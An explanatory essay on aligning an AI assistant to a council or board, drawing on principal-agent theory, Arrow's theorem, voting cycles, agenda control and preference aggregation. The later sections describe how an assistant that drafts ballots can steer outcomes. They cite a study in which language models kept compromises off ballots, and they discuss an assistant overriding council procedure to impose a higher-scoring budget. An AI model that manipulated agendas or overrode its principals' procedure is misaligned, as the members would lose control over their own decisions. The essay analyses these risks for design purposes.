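# Aligning AI to a collective principal that lacks a single will

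## Why a board or legislature is a hard principal to serve

A collective principal is a group of people who can instruct an agent only by deciding together, as a city council does by resolution or a company board by a recorded vote. The agent may be a civil servant, a law firm or an AI assistant that drafts documents and makes payments in the group's name. Serving such a group is harder than serving one person, partly because members disagree, but also because majority voting may fail to identify any option as the one the group wants, even when every member has a clear and consistent view. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Legislatures still pass budgets despite it because they have rules about who may propose or block a measure, the order in which members vote and what counts as a decision.

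### Principals, agents and alignment

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from the study of delegation. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets an agent act on a principal's behalf. The principal must be able both to make the grant and to take it back. By this definition, the US Congress becomes the president's principal when it lends him one of its own powers, such as writing environmental regulations, and can later withdraw it. Being able to impeach him is not enough. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, gives the example of homeowners, who can hire a plumber because they own the pipes. A plumber who fixes the pipes without being asked is not their agent.

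The definition does not require an agent to be obedient. Hawkins and colleagues use "agency slack" for independent action that the principal does not want. An agent may shirk, doing less work than it should, or it may shift the policy toward its own preferences, which they call slippage. Slack differs from discretion, which a principal grants on purpose by naming a goal and leaving the means open. For example, a commander may order a lieutenant to take a hill without saying how.

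In AI research, alignment means making an AI system act reliably on the values of the person or people it serves. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find that most work in the field treats those values as preferences. A system aligned with one person would then satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can, and a system aligned with several people would do the same for their aggregate preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both goals. They argue that aggregate preferences may be a poor guide to people's welfare, are intractable to optimize, and give people a reason to misreport what they want. They would rather hold an AI system to standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A council poses a more basic problem, because it may have no aggregate preference to satisfy.

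Developers have mostly built AI assistants for one user at a time. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace this to the format of the training data, in which a conversation has a single slot for "the user". When several people write to the same assistant, the software usually puts all their messages in that slot, labeled by name. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on simulated office work with several users. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to carry on and post updates on a personal blog. The models frequently failed to keep stable priorities when users' aims conflicted. Yang and colleagues conclude that an assistant needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts, and warn that without one it may favor whoever writes most assertively.

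Their test supplies such a rule by giving each simulated user an authority level from one to ten and letting the higher level prevail. That works for an office with a chief executive, but each council member has one vote, so an assistant that looks for the most senior member will not find one.

### Collective and multiple principals

An agent can answer to several people or institutions in two ways. Tierney, following the political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins, distinguishes them by the number of contracts. An agent with multiple principals has a separate contract with each. A US government agency, for example, answers to Congress and to the president, and either can reward or punish it without the other's consent. The European Commission likewise answers to the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament. An agent of a collective principal has a single contract with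 the whole group. No member can change its terms alone, and if the members cannot agree on a change, the existing terms stand.

Collective principals are the more common kind in politics. *The Politics of Collective Principals* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2022) lists legislatures, international organizations and interest groups as examples, and repeats Kiewiet and McCubbins's worry that such a principal "may be unable to announce a single preference". *Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney, 2003) develops a theory of how states control the organizations they create, including under common agency, where one agent answers to more than one actor. It tests the theory against World Bank reforms and lending from 1980 to 2000. *Who delegates?* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney, 2006) compares models of the principal in development aid. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter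 et al., 2025) counts that work among the studies in which coalitions of states gain influence over the Bank through its voting rules.

Tierney complains that researchers often treat each member of a collective principal as a principal in its own right. They then ask whether an international organization is accountable to one state, to two, to the majority or to the richest. Tierney instead looks at the rule by which the group gives orders. A NATO commander in Kosovo answers to an executive council that acts by unanimity, so no single government can change his orders. The World Bank's board acts by a majority of shares, which as few as eight of 181 states could hold. The World Health Organization's assembly acts by a simple majority of states.

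Tierney's main case is the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. In 1991 the Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq was giving up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and left the inspectors free to choose which sites to visit. New orders required nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members. In 1995 UNSCOM set up a unit to uncover hidden weapons work, over Russia's opposition. In 1998 Russia and France complained that the inspectors were too aggressive. The inspectors carried on as before under their existing mandate, because complaints from two members were not an order and the Council was too divided over sanctions to issue one.

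Tierney regards this as faithful service to the real principal. But the deadlock that protected the inspectors from individual governments also gave them great latitude, since nobody could easily correct them. Two years earlier, however, Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had written that the inspectors had wide discretion but little autonomy, because the United States and other members constantly pressed them for particular results. The two accounts are compatible if formal authority is distinguished from informal pressure. Only the Council's orders bound the inspectors, but individual governments still pressured them. A message from one councillor to the council's AI assistant has the same standing as the French complaint, and the assistant is likely to receive many such messages.

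An assistant that has a valid resolution from a board or legislature can often treat the body as one client. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) hold that one may treat principals who act collectively as a single principal. Their example is the shareholders of a public company, who may disagree about its aims but whose procedures guarantee a decision on what to pay the managers. But treating the body as one client leaves out how it reached its decision, and a different procedure might have produced a different decision from the same opinions.

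In Anesi and Buisseret's model, a group of principals bargains repeatedly with an agent whose costs they do not know, and before each offer they may vote to amend their own voting rules. If the players care enough about the short run, the rules drift toward the dictatorship of a single member, either openly or through control of the agenda, and the group then has a single will, that member's. This happens because members who want a generous offer that the agent is sure to accept may lack the votes for it. Another member may be willing to supply those votes, but only in return for lasting control over later offers.

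An AI system may also answer to a whole population. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose that stakeholders, often including the public at large, should have a say at each stage of a system's development, from whether to build it to how it behaves in use. The mathematics overlaps with that of a council, because both require a method for combining conflicting preferences. But a council has its own procedure for reaching decisions and the authority to give orders once it has reached one. A population does not meet, so somebody else has to draw the sample, word the questions and choose the method, and nobody in the sample has the authority to tell the system to stop.

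### A council of three

For example, a town council might have three members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who share an AI assistant. The assistant drafts the budget papers and carries out whatever budget the council adopts. There are five possible budgets. The library budget (L) spends the town's spare money on a new library, the roads budget (R) spends it on repairs, the tax cut (T) returns it to residents, and the mixed package (M) does a little of each. The last option (S) repeats last year's budget. A budget needs two of the three votes to pass, and if none passes, S takes effect as the fallback.

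| Place in the ranking | Value to the member | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | L | R | T |
| 2nd | 7 | R | T | L |
| 3rd | 6 | M | M | M |
| 4th | 4 | S | S | S |
| 5th | 0 | T | L | R |

The values show how strongly each member prefers one budget to another. Ana, for example, would be nearly as happy with the mixed package as with roads but would hate the tax cut. A majority vote counts only which of two budgets each member ranks higher, so the strength of these preferences doesn't affect the result.

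Suppose the council compares the budgets two at a time and everyone votes sincerely. L beats R by 2 to 1 because Ana and Chloe rank L higher. R beats T by 2 to 1 because Ana and Ben prefer roads to the tax cut. But T beats L by 2 to 1 because Ben and Chloe rank T higher, even though L beat R and R beat T.

| Vote | Winner | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| L against R | L, 2 to 1 | Ana, Chloe | Ben |
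| R against T | R, 2 to 1 | Ana, Ben | Chloe |
| T against L | T, 2 to 1 | Ben, Chloe | Ana |
| L against M, and L against S | L, 2 to 1 each time | Ana, Chloe | Ben |
| R against M, and R against S | R, 2 to 1 each time | Ana, Ben | Chloe |
| T against M, and T against S | T, 2 to 1 each time | Ben, Chloe | Ana |
| M against S | M, 3 to 0 | Ana, Ben, Chloe | nobody |

This is a majority cycle, because one majority prefers L to R, another prefers R to T, and another prefers T to L. Such a circular preference is called intransitive. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and the council has none. L, R and T each lose to one of the other two, M loses to all three, and S loses to every other option.

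Each member ranks the five budgets consistently from best to worst. The cycle arises because a different pair forms the majority in each of the three votes: Ana and Chloe, then Ana and Ben, then Ben and Chloe. No pair agrees on all three comparisons. This cycle includes three of the five budgets, but under some conditions a cycle can include every option.

Suppose the council has passed nothing and the assistant tries to do what the council wants. It starts to carry out L, but Ben and Chloe point out that a majority prefers T. It switches to T, and Ana and Ben point out that a majority prefers R. It switches to R, and Ana and Chloe point out that a majority prefers L. The assistant has followed a majority each time and is back where it began. Switching to the mixed package, M, would not end the objections, because a majority prefers each of L, R and T to M. Better information about the members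 would not help either, because the assistant already knows their full rankings.

### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to blame the method and look for a better way to turn three rankings into one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof of how little there is to find. Arrow listed some modest-looking conditions for a procedure that takes in everyone's ranking and gives out a ranking for the group. Applied to the council, and in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, the conditions are these:

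- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for any rankings the members might have, however awkward the combination.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers one budget to another, as all three prefer M to S, the council's ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the council's ranking must always follow.
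- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the council's ranking of L against R depends only on how the members rank L against R, and not on where they place T, M or S.

When two or more council members rank three or more options, any procedure for combining their rankings must fail at least one of the five conditions.

Familiar methods differ in which condition they give up. Pairwise majority voting fails on social ordering, as the council has found. If the council adopted Ana's ranking every time, it would satisfy every condition except non-dictatorship. The Borda count gives up independence. With five options, it gives four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on down to zero for last. On the council, L, R and T earn seven points each, M six and S three, which is a proper ranking with a three-way tie at the top. But suppose Ben comes to like the roads budget less and moves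 it down to fourth place, still above the library. R now has four points to L's seven, so their tie is broken even though all three members compare L and R just as they did before. A member who understands the method can use this to shift the result by misplacing options that have no chance of winning.

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to mean that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others reply that nobody should expect a voting method to meet all of Arrow's conditions. The theorem's limits are as important as its result to someone designing an assistant.

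Arrow proved that no method is safe against every possible combination of rankings, but many combinations cause no trouble. Suppose the budgets differed only in how much they spent, and each member had a favorite amount and liked a budget less the further it was from that amount in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that pairwise majority voting then yields an ordering if the number of voters is odd. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the rankings behind Condorcet's cycle cannot be single-peaked. If preferences over three options are single-peaked, the middle option is nobody's least favorite. But Ana likes T least, Ben likes L least and Chloe likes R least, so none of these can go in the middle, and the council's disagreement about what to spend the money on doesn't fit on a single scale.

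The theorem also applies only to rankings. Arrow deliberately left out strength of feeling because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The conclusion no longer follows if members can grade the options on a shared scale, or if their utilities are comparable. Adding the values in the first table gives budget M 18, L, R and T 17 each, and S 12. M's win depends on Ana's 10 meaning the same as Ben's 10, and M would lose a majority vote against each of L, R and T.

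A council can still make decisions despite Arrow's theorem. The theorem is about deriving a complete ranking of the options from the members' preferences, and a council seldom needs one. If it has to pass a budget by the end of the year, it can vote on the proposals in a fixed order and adopt the one left after the last vote, though which budget wins may depend on the order.

### A "they" that has to act as an "it"

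In 1992 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle wrote that Congress is a "they", not an "it". He was criticizing the habit of asking what Congress intended by a law, but the phrase fits any body that acts by voting. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) explains the reasoning behind it. Majority preferences can cycle, so an outcome may depend more on who set the agenda than on any will of the majority. Members may also vote the same way for opposite reasons.

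Some scholars think the worry is overblown. The law professors Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey argue that real legislatures are far more stable than the theory of cycles would suggest. Doerfler's own objection is that a group can have an intention even if its members' attitudes don't add up to one. For example, a company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they have left legal strategy to its general counsel. Doerfler does not think Congress forms intentions this way, because its members have not agreed to treat the views of a bill's sponsors as authoritative. In law, however, Congress is clearly a single entity. The Constitution gives the legislative power to Congress as a body, and no member can establish a court alone.

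An assistant has to treat the council both as one body and as individual members. Only the council as a whole can give it orders, but the wishes behind those orders are the separate wishes of Ana, Ben and Chloe. A design for such an assistant has to answer three questions.

It can be unclear who may instruct a council's assistant. The assistant might take instructions only from the council in session, or also from the chair, or from any two members together. The council might put one member in charge of a subject, as a company puts its counsel in charge of its lawsuits.

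The assistant needs a rule for what counts as an instruction. Ana and Chloe, a majority, could each write to it that they prefer the library to roads. The next morning, Ben and Chloe, also a majority, could write that they prefer the tax cut to the library. All of these messages would be accurate. If they bind the assistant, it faces the cycle of majority preferences again. If only a formal resolution binds it, somebody must decide which resolutions come to a vote, and the assistant must work out what the wording covers.

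The assistant must also decide what to do when the council gives no instruction. Under the rules, S takes effect as the budget, but bills fall due and residents write in while the council is still arguing. The assistant could stop work or continue under its last valid mandate, as the inspectors in Iraq did. It could also suggest M to the members, since all three prefer it to S.

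## Voting cycles and the power to set the agenda

The agenda setter is whoever decides which budgets the council votes on and in what order. When majority preferences run in a cycle, the agenda setter can often choose the result without casting a vote or breaking a rule.

### How the order of votes picks the budget

Many legislatures use the amendment procedure, in which two options go to a vote, the loser drops out, and the winner faces the next option until one remains. The council can vote on the library (L), roads (R) and the tax cut (T) in three different orders.

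| Order of votes | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| L against R, then the winner against T | T | R |
| R against T, then the winner against L | L | T |
| T against L, then the winner against R | R | L |

If everyone votes sincerely, the budget that enters last always wins, because the first vote eliminates the only budget that could beat it. A chair who wants the tax cut therefore holds the first vote between the library and roads.

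Members who look ahead vote differently. In that same order, Ana can see that the library would lose the final vote to the tax cut, which she likes least. She does better by voting first for roads, which would beat the tax cut. Voting theorists call this sophisticated voting. It defeats the chair's plan, but a chair who expects it can get the tax cut by opening with roads against the tax cut. Each of the three budgets still has an order that produces it. A last vote against the fallback (S) would make no difference, because L, R and T all beat it.

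The agenda setter can also influence the result by grouping the options. Suppose the council first votes on a question that splits the three budgets into two groups, and each member votes for the group that includes their favorite. If the question is whether to fund a project or return the money to residents, Ana and Ben choose a project, and the library then beats roads. If the question is whether to build the library, Ben and Chloe vote no, and roads then beats the tax cut. If the question is whether to repair the roads, Ana and Chloe vote no, and the tax cut then beats the library. All three questions sound neutral, but each leads to a different budget.

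Much of the theory deals only with the amendment procedure, but *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that Congress often uses other types of agenda. When the analysis includes every type that common parliamentary practice allows, agendas have more influence on the outcome, even when members vote strategically.

### Budgets as points in a space

A real council can spend any amount on the library and on roads, rather than choosing among five budgets, so each possible budget is a point on a graph with library spending on one axis and road spending on the other. In the simplest version of this spatial model, each member has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to it.

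A budget's win set is the set of budgets that would beat it in a majority vote. In the five-budget example, the win set of the tax cut contains only roads, and the win set of S contains the other four budgets. A budget is safe from replacement if its win set is empty.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a point on such a map has an empty win set. In the typical case with an odd number of members, one member's ideal point is exactly at that spot, and the others form pairs whose members want to move the budget in exactly opposite directions. Any proposed change then wins over at most one member of each pair, and the member in the middle votes against it.

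A small change in one member's ideal point can upset this balance. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends Plott's result to a continuous spread of voters. As in Plott's result, the voters who want to move in any range of directions must exactly balance those who want to move in the opposite range.

### McKelvey's theorems

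McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied members who prefer budgets closer to their own ideal. He proved that with two or more dimensions and no unbeaten point, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Majority cycles can therefore include budgets far from the middle of the map. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two members' preferences coincide locally. The chain can end at a point that everyone likes less than some alternative.

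Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain this geometrically. If no budget is unbeaten, every budget loses to some other budget further from the center of the members' ideal points. An agenda setter can therefore lead the council outward one vote at a time. Once the council is far enough out, almost any budget nearer the center will win a majority, so the setter can propose the target budget in the last vote.

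A variant of the council example shows how this can leave everyone worse off. Suppose Ana wants to spend $80,000 on the library and $40,000 on roads. Ben wants the reverse, and Chloe wants to spend $40,000 on each and return the rest. Each member judges a budget only by its distance from their ideal, so their rankings differ somewhat from the original example. The table gives these distances for a series of budgets, with all amounts in thousands of dollars.

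| Library, roads | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Chloe's distance | Vote against the previous budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 14.1 | starting point |
| 65, 65 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 35.4 | passes with Ana and Ben |
| 20, 65 | 65.0 | 25.0 | 32.0 | passes with Ben and Chloe |
| 20, 20 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 28.3 | passes with Ana and Chloe |

Each proposal wins 2 to 1 because two members prefer it to the previous budget. Yet after three votes, the budget is twice as far from every member's ideal as the starting budget was. If anyone proposed the starting budget again, it would win 3 to 0, so the agenda setter has to end the voting before anyone can.

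### The flying club

The economists Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried out agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to, as they recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978). The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote how many aircraft to own and of which kinds. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members had strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained.

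Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. They designed the series of questions using a mathematical model of how people vote between groups of options, and the meeting chose a fleet they favored. One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so they also ran several series of laboratory experiments. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) conclude that the way options are grouped strongly influences what a group chooses, and that the effect is regular enough to model. In the 1978 paper, they write that the limits of the effect are not yet known.

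A later experiment gave the chair much less power. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) had committees of three vote on three separate proposals, any number of which could pass. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two. Purely selfish members would reject all three, whatever the order. In some sessions a chair chose the order of the votes, and in others a computer drew it at random. The study used data from 225 people, who each played 12 rounds.

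Members often voted for an early proposal that lost them points, apparently hoping that its beneficiary would return the favor. Most chairs ordered the proposals to suit themselves and gained from it, especially when votes were public. The other members did little to punish them, partly because chairs returned favors more often than ordinary members. The order of proposals can therefore matter even when they don't compete with one another.

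### Limits on the agenda setter

McKelvey's theorems leave open how many votes a chain needs. They also give the agenda setter a great deal of freedom. Feld and colleagues list five conditions for unlimited control:

- The setter knows every member's preferences.
- Members will vote for a change even if they barely prefer it.
- The setter can introduce each proposal after seeing the last result, or else members vote sincerely on a list they have seen in advance.
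- The status quo does not have to enter the voting last.
- The setter can offer as many proposals as it likes, however different they are from one another.

Publishing the whole list in advance can change the outcome substantially. In the spatial example, Ana and Ben would see that the budget of 20 for the library and 65 for roads will lose the final vote to 20 and 20, which is terrible for both of them. Ben would therefore vote against the 20 and 65 budget, even though he prefers it to 65 and 65. The council would end up with 65 and 65, which only Chloe opposes. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved more generally in 1984 that if members vote with foresight on a fixed list, the setter can't obtain any option that the status quo covers. Option A covers option B if A beats B and every option that beats A also beats B.

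Feld and colleagues measure the remaining freedom by the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line is a line across the map with at most half of the members' ideal points on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, the yolk shrinks to that point, which no other budget can beat. The bigger the yolk, the further the members are from Plott's perfect balance.

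If the yolk has radius *r*, one vote can move the outcome at most 2*r* further from its center, and *k* votes can move it at most 2*kr* further. If the list of proposals is fixed and members look ahead, the total outward movement is at most 4*r*, however long the list is. If the status quo also has to enter the voting last, the limit is 2*r*. One or two votes are enough, however, to reach any point closer to the center than the status quo.

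A rule against large changes makes outward movement even harder. Feld and colleagues consider a case where the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 units from the current policy. At a distance of 10 from the center, the setter can move policy less than 0.6 units farther out per vote, compared with 2 units without the rule. At a distance of 30, the setter can move it only 0.2 units farther out.

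The strength of this protection depends on the size of the group. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small, relative to the spread of opinion, when there are many voters. With three members, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle formed by their ideal points. In the spatial example, its radius is about $11,700, so a single vote could move the budget more than $23,000 further from the center. A small board or council is therefore more exposed to its agenda setter than a large parliament.

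### Committees that set their own agenda

If cycles made majority rule chaotic, committees whose members could propose whatever they liked might end up almost anywhere. Fiorina and Plott tested this in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978) by paying members of five-person committees according to which point on a two-dimensional map the group chose. Members could argue for a proposal but couldn't reveal how much money it would earn them. The researchers compared the results with the predictions of more than a dozen models.

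The best predictor of the committees' decisions was the core, the set of options that no group with enough votes to act would agree to replace. Under majority rule, these are the unbeaten options. When the researchers arranged the payoffs so that no core existed, the decisions were still more predictable than some of the theory had suggested. Committees playing for small sums also behaved quite differently from those playing for larger ones.

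One detail of the study supports the view that procedure matters. Other researchers had ended an experiment as soon as a proposal had beaten five alternatives. Fiorina and Plott let their committees continue, and in 17 of 40 experiments in one series, a proposal that had beaten at least five alternatives was not the final decision. The other researchers' stopping rule would have changed those results, assuming members behaved the same way. The experiments are good evidence that open discussion doesn't lead to outcomes scattered across the whole range of possible proposals, but weaker evidence about what happens when one person controls every proposal.

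### How often majorities cycle

Political scientists disagree about how common cycles are outside the laboratory. William Riker's best-known example is a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives to help pay for school construction. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The amendment passed, but the amended bill failed. Riker argued that a majority would have preferred the original bill to no bill. If so, majorities preferred the amended bill to the original, the original to no bill, and no bill to the amended bill.

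The House never voted between the original bill and no bill, so Riker had to infer which it preferred. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie disputes Riker's reading of this case and others, and argues that nearly all the published examples of political cycles are mistaken. Such disputes are hard to settle because legislatures seldom vote on every pair of options. A real cycle can therefore go unnoticed, and a researcher who guesses wrongly how a missing vote would have gone can report a cycle that didn't exist.

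Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, surveyed the known cases and judged the question "still unsettled". The research consisted of 47 studies covering 265 elections, and nearly all the studies looked at only a few. Likely examples of the paradox include two cases from the Dutch lower house in the 1990s. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time.

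The largest recent study, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), found almost no voting cycles. It used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of options. None of the 212 parliamentary elections produced a cycle. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. They also redrew each sample 10,000 times, and in most elections none of the new samples contained a cycle.

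This is strong evidence that cycles are rare when large electorates compare parties or presidential candidates. Barbaro and Kurella suggest a reason, which is that one or a few political divisions may shape most voters' opinions of the parties. But dividing a budget is a different kind of choice. Suppose three council members are sharing $90,000 among their districts and start with $30,000 each. Any two can agree to take $45,000 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of them $50,000 and keep $40,000, and so on. Every split loses to another, however reasonable the members are. The election data therefore can't rule out frequent cycles when boards and councils make decisions about money.

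### An assistant that drafts the options

An AI assistant that prepares a council's papers has agenda power even without a vote. It may choose which of many possible budgets the members see, which items to package together and which question to ask first. A language model in this position may also leave out a good option. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports voting games in which the model that controlled the ballot often kept a compromise off it.

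The assistant can use this power without meaning to. If it puts the library, roads and the tax cut to the vote in alphabetical order, the tax cut wins when members vote sincerely. Putting the budgets in the order members submitted them would favor whoever submitted last. Every order favors some budget, so an assistant that chooses the order influences the result even if it has no preference of its own. Drawing the order by lot would at least give each budget an equal chance of winning.

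Fast, easy drafting makes some of McKelvey's assumptions more realistic. A human clerk might need days to prepare a new budget after each vote, but an AI assistant can do it while the members are still in the room. It can also produce as many options as the agenda setter wants. An assistant that reads the members' messages may know their preferences well, although this depends on its access to information, not its drafting speed.

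Faster drafting doesn't make other assumptions more realistic. It doesn't change a rule that the status quo must enter the voting last. Members also still need time to read and vote on each proposal, and they may refuse to support a change that barely helps them, especially when a long series of small gains tests their patience. In the last vote of the spatial example, Ana's distance from her ideal fell only from 65.0 to 63.2.

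However, an agenda setter who can write each proposal after seeing the last result may not need a long chain of votes, even if the members look ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a setter who has no vote and can't make binding promises about future proposals. The members vote a fixed number of times, and the winner of each vote becomes the new default.

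Suppose the council has provisionally adopted the tax cut, two votes remain, and the assistant chooses its proposals according to Ana's ranking of the budgets. The assistant first proposes roads. Chloe likes the tax cut best and roads least, but she votes for roads because she anticipates the final vote. If the tax cut survives the first vote, the assistant will propose roads again, and Ana and Ben will pass it. If roads passes first, the assistant will then propose the library, which Ana and Chloe both prefer to roads. The council therefore adopts the library, which Ana ranks above both roads and the tax cut.

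Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, such a setter always gets its favorite option if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policies have three or more dimensions and people judge them by their distance from their own ideal policy. It can hold even when the members agree closely with one another and the setter wants something far from what they want.

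The condition fails with one dimension and often fails with two. A setter can therefore gain by adding an issue to the package, even one that everyone considers settled. If the package can also transfer money between the people involved, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. An assistant that combines several items into one resolution to save time could create these conditions by accident.

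The result assumes that everyone knows everyone's preferences, that no member can make a counterproposal, and that there is a deadline. *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2008) models a setter who can keep reopening a decision for as long as it wants. Members who can't make proposals then have a reason to protect one another's benefits, because each will need allies in later rounds, and the setter has less power. An annual budget usually has a deadline, so the council would get less of this protection.

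## Merging the members' preferences into one objective

An assistant could do without an agenda, so that nobody has to decide which budgets come to a vote or in what order. It would find out how much each member values each budget, combine the answers into a single score for each budget, and carry out the one that scores highest. But somebody still has to choose the formula for combining the answers, and different formulas can give the council different budgets.

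### The weighted sum

The usual formula is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, which are numbers for how much each member values each outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace its appeal among AI researchers to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person, and whoever chooses on their behalf, compares gambles consistently enough to count as maximizing expected utility. He added one requirement: if everyone prefers one gamble to another, the chooser must prefer it too. The chooser's utility for an outcome *x* then has to take this form:

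U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights are the same for every outcome, but the theorem doesn't determine their size. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He thought that someone choosing without knowing whose place they would occupy should treat every place as equally likely.

With equal weights, the assistant would adopt the mixed package (M), which totals 18 points, while the library (L), roads (R) and the tax cut (T) total 17 each. But each of those three would beat M in a vote, so the council's rules would let Ana and Chloe immediately replace M with L. An assistant that insisted on M because of its higher total would be overruling the procedure that gives the council its authority.

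M's lead also depends on numbers that nobody can check, because utility has no natural unit. If Ana multiplied all her numbers by 1.3, they would describe the same preferences, including her preferences between gambles, but L would then score 20 and M 19.8.

Members also have a reason to exaggerate. If Ana reports 12 for L instead of 10, L wins by 19 to 18. Capping the scale at 10 prevents that lie but not others. Ana can report 10 for R instead of 7, which raises R's score to 20. She then gets R, which she values at 7, instead of M, which she values at 6. Ben can do the same with T, and Chloe with L. If all three do it, L, R and T tie at 20. A random draw among them is worth 5.67 to each member on average, so everyone would have been better off if they had all been honest.

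*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes the same temptation to misreport among people who rate an AI system's responses. One evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6 either way, and in general nobody can bring a median closer to their own view by misreporting that view.

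The median would suit a council that had to settle a single number, such as total spending, but it works less well for choosing among budgets. When all members rate honestly, the median ratings of L, R and T are all 7. If Ana instead raises her rating of R to 10, the median for R rises to 10 and roads wins outright.

### Learning from what members do

An assistant could learn members' preferences by watching how they behave instead of asking them. AI researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person knows what they want and a robot must learn it to help. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people who want different things. In the paper's main version, each person first carries out a task while the robot watches. The robot then estimates everyone's rewards and acts to maximize their sum.

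A robot's only user gains by teaching it their preferences accurately, but when several people share a robot, each can gain by exaggerating how much they like something. Fickinger and colleagues show that a widely used family of learning algorithms is easy to manipulate in this way. Someone who knows what the others will demonstrate can quickly compute the misleading demonstration that serves them best. The researchers compare this to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters trained it to make racist comments in less than a day, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

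A better algorithm can't remove the problem completely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that very few methods give every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Such a method must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person choose from a menu, or pick at random between methods of these two kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues avoid this result by having the robot learn from actions that themselves matter to the person, an arrangement they call "collegial". Each person now cares about both the direct reward from their own action and the reward from what the robot does afterwards, and β is the weight of the first relative to the second. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to some maximum *K*, honesty is everyone's best strategy once β is greater than *K*. In a single choice, for example, a person who lies loses at least one unit of direct reward, weighted by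 β, and gains at most *K* from the robot. If rewards are not whole numbers, β must exceed *K* divided by the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one.

A smaller β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider a vote among three people on three options, where the option with the most first choices wins and ties are broken at random. When β is 0, a third of all possible preferences give a voter some reason to adjust their vote to what the others do, compared with only a ninth when β is 1.

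Suppose each councillor also had an allowance to spend in their own part of town, and the assistant learned their priorities from how they spent it. The council's values run from 0 to 10, so the guarantee would hold only if the allowance mattered to each councillor more than ten times as much as the town budget. That condition might be met when a robot learns from people's daily work, but it is unlikely to be met for a council, whose joint decisions usually have the most at stake.

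Watching people also reveals little beyond their first choices. M is nobody's favorite, so an assistant that saw each member pursue their favorite would never learn that M has the highest total. Fickinger and colleagues propose a second mechanism to deal with this, in which each person works with the robot repeatedly and is rewarded only for actions they haven't chosen before. People therefore go through their options from best to worst. An option gets one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on. The robot then chooses at random in proportion to the points, although there is a 50% chance it will stop early and choose with equal probabilities.

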